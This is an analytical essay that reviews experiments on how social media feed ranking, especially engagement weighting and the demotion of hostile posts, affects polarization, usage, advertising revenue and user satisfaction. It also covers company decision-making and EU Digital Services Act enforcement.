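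Besides rewarding engagement, X's algorithm also brought in posts from strangers and showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. The experiment tested all these features together, so lowering only the weight on replies might have a different effect.

### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of hostile posts and left most of the feed unchanged. They built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and re-ranked it before it appeared. *Science* published the study in November 2025. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable, because outsiders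 could now change a feed without the platform's cooperation.

A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The software classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11 per cent of the average participant's feed.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three. The 1,256 people who finished were split between two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

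The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Participants surveyed inside the feed also reported changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey. Sessions, likes and reshares did not change significantly, and 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

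Both main results only just reached significance. The 95 per cent range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. If the true effect were 2.11 degrees, an experiment this precise would detect it only a little over half the time. Results that narrowly reach significance tend to overstate the real effect. But two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the team had predicted, and that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

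Surprisingly, adding 23 per cent more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing 91 per cent of them. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics, so they may have been more persuasive than the posts people usually saw. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, writes that the content stayed the same and only the ranking changed, which is true only of the experiment that reduced exposure. Becker also argues that small shifts would add up across millions of users over months or years, but a survey taken one day after a one-week treatment can't show whether they last or grow.

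This treatment resembles a demotion more than a cut in engagement weights, because a model scored each post by its text. The team also found that participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with other political posts. If that holds generally, lower weights would push political posts down but do little to push hostile ones below the rest. However, the extension recorded the behaviour of a small group, and a platform's predictions reflect far more data. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking did select angrier and more hostile political tweets.

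### Five rankers over six months

Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, led a much longer experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five new ranking algorithms, or "rankers", on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Outside teams designed three of them for a competition judged by experts. The sample was 9,386 American adults who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. About two-sevenths of those who joined kept the platforms' own ranking, and about a seventh were assigned to each ranker.

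Two of the rankers reordered posts and comments using classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. The first put constructive items at the top, scoring them for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second used the formula

score = constructive − ½ × manipulative − ½ × toxic

where each term is an average of several classifiers. The manipulative term covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a group made up of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxic term covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

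The other three rankers brought in new posts. One replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. Another added news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15 per cent of what a person saw. The third replaced civic posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

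The main measure combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant amount. The table gives the results for each ranker. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 per cent level, and a negative number in the experience column means a worse experience.

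| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Posts that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| News added | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
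| Posts for both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

All five rankers had estimates in the hoped-for direction, but the experiment can't establish which worked best. Only the ranker that both demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones had a significant effect, but it did not differ significantly from the ranker that only promoted constructive posts. The results therefore don't show that demotion matters more than promotion. Adding news worked about as well as either of these rankers, without removing anything.

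On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.48 degrees, from an average of about 40. That reverses about two and a half years of the long-run rise in the United States, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The team presents it as similar to the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, about half of the improvement in the combined measure came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so the comparable change in warmth towards opponents is probably less than one degree.

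Cooler feelings towards one's own party may still be useful, since Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers feel slightly better about their own side as well as worse about the other. But someone who has lost faith in both parties may dislike opponents as much as before, and the smaller gap between their feelings towards the two parties would look like progress if it were the only measure.

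Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registration of the trial, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), lists ten primary outcomes. A strict correction for that many tests divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by ten. The fall in polarization would no longer be significant at that threshold, but the worsening of users' experiences still would be. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the estimated effect on polarization was only −0.015 and not significant. That group was smaller, so its estimate is less precise and doesn't prove that the effect depends on X.

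Support for partisan violence did not fall. The estimated effect was slightly positive, at 0.020 standard deviations, and its margin of error makes a reduction as large as the one in polarization unlikely. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to reduce affective polarization mainly in the hope of preventing violence. Empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, but general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

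The surveys give weaker evidence of the lasting effect than the experiment's six-month length suggests, though the team argues that six months was probably long enough to capture it. About 60 per cent of the follow-up answers came from the week before the November election, when three of the rankers had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for about two weeks at most on Facebook. Only 53 per cent of the sample answered any follow-up survey, though the share was similar with and without the new rankers.

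### Time spent and reported experiences

According to the published totals, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites together, so these are changes of roughly 7, 11 and 11 per cent. The team does not know why time on X rose while time on the other two fell.

The totals for time spent probably don't describe all five rankers. They match the paper's separate estimates for the two Jigsaw rankers to within a thousandth of a minute, while a simple average of the five results for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who started on matching dates, and the control group's start dates matched only those of the two Jigsaw rankers. The results for individual rankers are a better guide, and they include a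 significant fall in time spent on X for the posts meant to suit both parties.

The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is a fair statement of what can happen. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization with no significant change in total time across the three sites. It did reduce time on Facebook, which would matter to the company.

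Users' reports of their experiences got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions asked whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from the rankers that added news or posts defying stereotypes, and was concentrated among Democrats. News can be depressing, and the stereotype ranker also removed political posts that people may have valued. The team adds that, unlike a company, it had no real chance to test the rankers on users first.

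None of the rankers lowered an engagement weight. The two Jigsaw rankers came closest, because they ordered posts without using predicted engagement. But they usually received only the 50 or so posts that each platform had already chosen, largely by engagement, so someone who scrolled through all of them saw the same posts as before in a different order. A platform could lower the weight when ranking thousands of candidate posts and replace many of the hostile ones.

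### Building both feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers using it can control both the engagement ranking and its replacement. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment that Northwestern's William Brady led with 2,000 American partisans around the 2024 election. Each participant got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

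Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. People with the engagement feed also came to think that their network disliked the other party more, but this does not necessarily mean that they disliked it more themselves.

The redesigned feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. However, the researchers built the engagement algorithm themselves, and a large company's system might well perform better. According to an online summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the redesigned feed did not significantly change animosity. The team had planned for effects of about 0.20 standard deviations, seven times the size of the effect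 in Stray's experiment, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

Reports of the study disagree about what the new algorithm did. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that it only limited the loudest accounts, without judging content. Northwestern University reports that it also demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive dialogue. If so, limiting extreme users can't explain all of the fall in toxicity. The reports also disagree about whether people with the engagement feed overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts.

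This is the best of these experiments for judging engagement ranking as a whole, because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked. It is weaker evidence about reducing the weight of engagement only for political posts, because the redesigned feed changed several things at once, for posts on every subject.

### Why the measured effects are small

Weak treatments are part of the explanation. About half of the participants in Stray's experiment said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of eight and a half minutes on the three sites. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones, whereas a platform could change its feeds on every device. Martin Saveski, who worked on the earlier X experiment, told the science journalist Simon Makin that building such a tool for apps is "technically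 more difficult".

Ten times the exposure would not necessarily have ten times the effect. The experiments on X and Facebook that switched off the algorithm were stronger treatments in that sense, and they found no significant change in affective polarization. People also form their views of the other party from television, family and the politicians themselves, so even a much better feed might change those views only slightly.

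One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a short video, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. A ranking change has a smaller effect, but a platform can maintain it for everyone. Stray's team suggests that this effect might even build up over time. This is hard to reconcile with the team's view that the experiment had already captured the lasting effect, unless the further gains come from changes in what other people post.

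These experiments can't measure such changes, because everyone outside them still posts for the old ranking. The team expects a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing material. The Bluesky results cast some doubt on this, since none of the feeds significantly changed what participants posted, liked or shared. According to the online summary, 5 per cent of participants accounted for 75 per cent of engagement with toxic posts, so the effect would depend heavily on a few very active people.

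Changes in creators' behavior could matter more, since lowering the weight of engagement for everyone would remove some of the reward for attacks. But parties might find new ways to provoke, or move their attacks to another platform, so the unmeasured effect could be smaller than the team hopes.

A platform could measure part of the effect on hostility between groups by randomising authors instead of readers. It would lower the engagement weights on posts by some politicians and publishers, for all their readers, and leave the weights unchanged for others. After several months, raters would judge how hostile the authors' posts were, without knowing which authors had the lower weights. To avoid favouring one candidate over a rival, the platform could run the test outside election periods and assign all the politicians in a constituency to the same test group.

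## Weighing the costs in usage and user satisfaction

A ranking change that makes political posts less hostile may still reduce a platform's visits, goodwill or revenue. People arguing about these losses often conflate four things. Engagement in a session is what people do after opening the app, such as clicking, commenting and scrolling. Retention is whether they still open it months later. Satisfaction is what they say about the feed when asked. Advertising revenue depends on how many ads they see and what advertisers pay for each one.

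Usage and user satisfaction can move in different directions. Twitter users spent more time with the ranked feed but preferred the political tweets in the chronological one. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users reported slightly worse experiences, while time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook and Reddit. A team that only checks whether a change reduces engagement may reject one that users would have welcomed, or approve one that slowly drives them away.

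### Why a company might give up engagement

In a 2023 essay, Cunningham argues that platforms want engagement mainly because it helps retention. They usually measure retention by daily active users, the number of people who open the product on a given day. For most listed platforms, a user count is the only non-financial figure in their quarterly results, and Cunningham knows of none that publishes total engagement. Individual teams still pursue engagement because it is easier to measure. Nobody can directly observe how much one post helps keep a user for a year.

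Company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention, according to Cunningham. YouTube made this kind of trade in 2012, when it began ranking videos by expected watch time instead of expected clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention later improved.

Ranking by engagement helps retention. In experiments, it typically raises daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by at least 10 per cent compared with a chronological feed. The chronological feed that Meta tested in 2020 reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Removing engagement from the ranking of a single subject should reduce usage much less.

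Demoting clickbait often improves retention because clickbait disappoints people who click on it. Demoting hostile content, which Cunningham groups with nudity and bad language as "sensitive" content, may not improve retention. A partisan who opens an attack on the other party gets what they expected and may well return to see more.

Cunningham's appendix has a formula that makes the difference clearer. It predicts how much a post helps retention from its engagement and one other property, x:

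predicted retention = [(a − bc) × engagement + (b − ac) × x] ÷ (1 − c²)

Let a be the correlation between engagement and retention, b the correlation between x and retention, and c the correlation between engagement and x, with all variables on a common scale. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. If x is quality, which tends to go with lower engagement, c might be −0.2. A company that wants retention should then give quality a weight of about 0.17, half the 0.33 it gives engagement. If x is hostility, which tends to go with higher engagement, c might be +0.2. The best weight on hostility is then about +0.04, so the company would promote hostile posts slightly more than their engagement alone justifies.

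With these illustrative numbers, the result depends on whether b is above or below 0.06. Cunningham describes the correlation between sensitive content and retention as positive in the text but lists it as zero in the appendix table. If it is zero, the best weight is −0.06, so a mild penalty on hostile posts would improve retention. A company therefore has to measure the correlation for its own political posts before assuming that calmer ones will drive users away.

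### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how people respond when hostile content is hidden. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. It recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, without telling them. The extension counted a text as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten raters would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

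The average toxicity of what the treated group saw fell by 73 per cent. The platforms' software did not seem to adapt to this change, since it kept offering these users as much toxic material as before.

| Daily change for treated users | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Minutes spent | −1.3 (9%) | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 (7%) |
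| Ads offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | not measured |

People read less and opened fewer arguments, but their likes, posts and reposts changed much less, so a company that watched only public reactions could have missed most of the effect. Time spent is also an imprecise guide to revenue, because ads on Facebook fell by far more than time spent did.

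The treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which is about four-fifths of the time that the three platforms lost. Engagement fell more among people whose feeds had been more toxic than the median before the experiment. The treated users' own posts became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter.

Cunningham found the results of an earlier version odd, because filtering a small share of Facebook's content seemed to reduce consumption by several times as much. The same is true of the 2025 version. The extension hid about 5 per cent of Facebook content, and the amount that users scrolled through, including the hidden items, fell by 23 per cent, or about five items for each one hidden. Cunningham also suspected that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. The team found no sign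 of this, and 91 per cent of treated users and 87.5 per cent of the control group finished. Under a stricter calculation, which allows for the same person behaving similarly from day to day, the overall fall in engagement is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The fall in engagement is more believable than its estimated size.

The result suggests that even a change limited to some topics can reduce usage. The extension left more than 90 per cent of the content alone and barely altered the mix of topics, yet people used Facebook less. But hiding a post is harsher than lowering its score, and a platform that lowers scores can fill the space with the next-best posts from thousands of candidates. The extension also hid swearing and insults on any subject, not just politics. The 9 per cent fall in time spent therefore does not predict the effect of cutting the weights on political posts.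 When Facebook made such a cut, visits fell by 0.18 per cent.

### What happened when a platform stopped personalising

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform, given the pseudonym TipTop, that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The platform's most popular posts are religious, and many others are good-morning greetings that people forward on WhatsApp. From February to December 2023, two million randomly chosen users got a random selection of new posts in their language, while six million others kept the personalised feed.

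The analysis covers the first month and about 232,000 active users who read Hindi. Kalra focused on toxic posts because of the hostility towards India's Muslim minority, and used software from Google's Jigsaw unit to identify them. The table compares all active users with the 20% whose feeds had been most toxic beforehand and the 20% whose feeds had been least toxic.

| First month | All active users | Most toxic feeds before | Least toxic feeds before |
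|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 → 14 | 38 → 19 | 10 → 13 |
| Posts of any kind viewed | −14% | −23% | no fall |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | no increase |

Total time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, from almost seven hours a month to about four and a half. Time fell more than the number of posts viewed, so users apparently spent less time on each post as well.

Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the 27 per cent fall in views of toxic posts mainly to reduced use by people with a strong interest in them. The averages suggest that reduced use explains about half of the fall, since users viewed 14 per cent fewer posts in total. The other half came from toxic posts becoming roughly 15 per cent less common among the posts users did view.

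Users made some effort to get back the toxic posts they had lost. They searched more, but posts found by searching were too small a share of viewing to matter much. When they saw a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out what they like. It could also mean that some people share a few hostile posts a month whatever the feed contains, so the rate rises when the supply shrinks. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, those who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. Political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

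The 35 per cent loss is a very poor estimate for a change limited to politics. Random selection also gave people a worse choice of the greetings and devotional posts that most of them came for, while politics was the least popular genre on the platform. The differences between users are more useful. People with a strong taste for hostile posts are likely to account for much of the lost usage, and some of them will go elsewhere. People who had seen little hostility saw more of it when average posts replaced their personalised ones. A company that cuts engagement weights on political posts should therefore check that the replacement signals don't show more hostile posts to people who had seen few.

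### Whether behaviour shows what people want

Engineers often argue that people's behavior reveals their preferences, so a company that overrides their clicks is being paternalistic. Kalra's results give this argument some support. When the software stopped supplying hostile posts, the people who had seen the most used the platform less, kept sharing the hostile posts they found and turned to other apps.

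Kalra also estimated how far the feed shapes what people share:

toxic share of posts shared = (toxic share of feed)^0.16 × (user's own taste)^0.84

If the toxic share of a feed halves, the toxic share of what the user passes on falls by only about 10 per cent. But the model infers a user's taste from what that person shared before the experiment, when the personalised feed was already influencing them. It therefore can't distinguish a fixed preference from a habit the feed helped to create, and one month is a short time to lose a habit.

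The opposing argument is that a click shows only what caught someone's attention. A person may dislike an insulting post and still be unable to resist reading the replies. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a later task. There was some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a comparable neutral one, and they found it less entertaining. They found a post with swearing more entertaining than a clean version, but the swearing made no clear difference to how much money they wanted. So clicks probably overstate how much people value hateful posts, but may be a fair guide to how they feel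 about swearing.

Surveying users also has faults. Users often rate misinformation as "informative" or worth their time, according to Cunningham. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) offered half of their participants a filter for toxic political posts on a fictional platform. The offer made people more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the same posts as more hostile than similar people without that choice did. A platform could therefore raise its satisfaction scores just by adding a setting, without making anyone's feed seem calmer.

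Seeing less hostility can also leave people worse off. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of other posts at random had no such effect. Hiding toxic posts also increased loneliness. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic.

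The team's explanation is that people learn what is going on around them even from a friend's angry post. This is plausible, though the sample is so small that the exact figures could easily change. The experiment also hid posts completely, whereas a friend's political rant with a lower score would often still appear. Still, the finding is a good reason to start with posts by politicians, publishers and influencers, and to be more careful with posts by friends.

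Returning to an app for months is better evidence of a preference than a single click, because people who regret the time they spend can stop, but some return out of habit or because their friends are there. If a change lowers engagement but retention and satisfaction hold up, a company can reasonably conclude that the change removed things people clicked on without valuing them. If retention and satisfaction both fall, users have probably lost something they wanted, and only the benefits to other people can justify the change.

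### Making the decision

A company should decide what losses it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise, the team that likes the change can excuse any loss, and a team with an engagement target can call any loss too large. Suppose the limit is a 0.3 per cent fall in visits and the test shows a fall of 0.18 per cent. If the margin of error is 0.08 points, the true loss is unlikely to exceed 0.26 per cent, so the change passes. If the margin is 0.20 points, the loss could be as high as 0.38 per cent. The company should then extend the test, because the true loss could exceed the limit even though the measured fall is not statistically significant.

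Measuring such small losses takes a huge sample. If the number of visits per person has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the rule of thumb used for the polarization experiments gives about 4.9 million people per group for an effect of 0.18 per cent. If people's earlier and later visits have a correlation of 0.9, about 940,000 per group are enough. Outside researchers with a browser extension can't recruit nearly that many people, so only the companies can measure the losses properly.

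The test should also run for months. In 2018, Facebook tried a mostly chronological feed and found that time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 experiment, the average loss over three months was 20 per cent. The two feeds were not identical, but a ten-day test could clearly have understated the loss. A short test can also make the loss look too large, as Facebook's quality terms appeared to reduce activity after a month but increase it after two years.

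Averages can hide large losses in small groups. If a religious minority makes up 1 per cent of users and its members visit 10 per cent less often, total visits fall by only 0.1 per cent, which is within a limit of 0.3 per cent. The company should therefore choose the groups it will examine in advance, give each its own limit, and recruit extra people from the smallest groups so that the estimates are precise enough. It should also look at heavy users separately, because they may account for most of the loss. If they do, the company has to find out whether they were mainly trading insults or organising a local campaign.

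Converting percentages into counts also helps. A fall of 0.18 per cent sounds negligible, but on two billion visits it is 3.6 million visits. The benefit should be counted in the same way. Suppose that people view 100 billion posts in the same period, that 3 per cent are political and that a tenth of those are hostile. If the change halves the number of hostile views, it removes 150 million of them, or about 42 for every lost visit. These figures for posts are only illustrative, and no formula can determine whether the exchange is worth it, but the ratio gives managers the right trade-off to discuss.

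### Why a company may decline, and who can press it

The company bears the cost of a calmer feed, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. In the 2022 experiment, users spent less time on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and most of that time went to other sites. A drop in toxic posting may also make life better for people who use other platforms or none. A company that considers only its own revenue will therefore do less to calm its feed than would be best for society. If users leave for a rival that still rewards hostility, society may not gain much, which is why Kalra argues for rules that cover all platforms.

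The lost advertising revenue varies enormously between countries. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads, showing a user 2.3 fewer ads a day costs Facebook about 1.5 cents, or $1.5 million a day for 100 million such users. Kalra estimates that showing everyone random posts would have cost TipTop about four million rupees (roughly $48,000) in the first month. The loss is small because TipTop's advertising is so cheap. Kalra also writes that each lost rupee corresponds to 2.5 fewer toxic posts viewed. That doesn't fit the other figures, since five fewer toxic posts viewed by each of 200 million users, divided by four million rupees, is about 250 per rupee.

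A company can recover some revenue by showing more ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, treats the number of ads as equivalent to a price, because ads take up users' attention. If time spent falls by 2 per cent and the company shows 2 per cent more ads per hour, revenue stays about the same, but the extra ads may drive people away and make the ranking change look worse than it is. Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a calmer feed, though there is little evidence for this. Twitter's average ad price fell from $1.75 per thousand impressions in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover worried many advertisers, but rose to $2.23 a year later.

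Companies do accept some costs. Cunningham writes that platforms often spend around 5 per cent of their total costs on moderation, partly out of moral duty and partly because of advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press. But they fear being seen to judge political speech. TipTop, for example, would not let Kalra target users or posts by how toxic they were, because it wanted to stay politically neutral. Such a company should find it easier to accept cutting the weight on comments, since the change applies to every party's posts.

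Outside pressure is strongest in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, every year, the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and public security. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing how they rank posts. They must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

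In late 2026, the European Commission was applying the Act to the design of feeds, but mostly to protect users' health. On 6 November, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's system could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding covers both how TikTok assessed the risk and what it did about it. TikTok called it "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In July, the Commission had made preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll, and Meta could be fined up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). Meta's legally binding commitments of 30 November are about reporting illegal content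 and handling complaints (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), so they don't change ranking.

None of these cases concerns engagement weights on political posts. But the Commission objects that interacting with one kind of video on TikTok brings more of the same, and a similar argument could apply to angry replies. If a company's own test had shown that a change reduced bullying and lowered visits by 0.18 per cent, the company would find it hard to argue that the change was unreasonable. Unfortunately, that gives companies a reason not to run such tests unless regulators require them.

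The right to choose another feed is a weaker tool for reducing conflict. A platform can comply by offering a chronological feed that few people choose, while politicians keep writing for the default one. A feed without profiling could also rank posts by their total number of comments, which requires no personal history but still promotes posts that start fights.

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) suggests that regulators could instead monitor the measures that ranking systems optimise and check how well they match users' long-term welfare. Cunningham describes a proposal by Lubin and Gilbert that would require platforms with more than 50 million users to report every quarter on the harm they may be causing, with separate figures for important groups. Such reports would reveal more about the effect of the weights than a tax on engagement would. They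 would also leave the choice of posts to the company, which matters in countries where the government is a party to the conflict. India has had rules for platforms since 2021, but Kalra writes that enforcement has been inconsistent and that officials can use the rules to stifle dissent.
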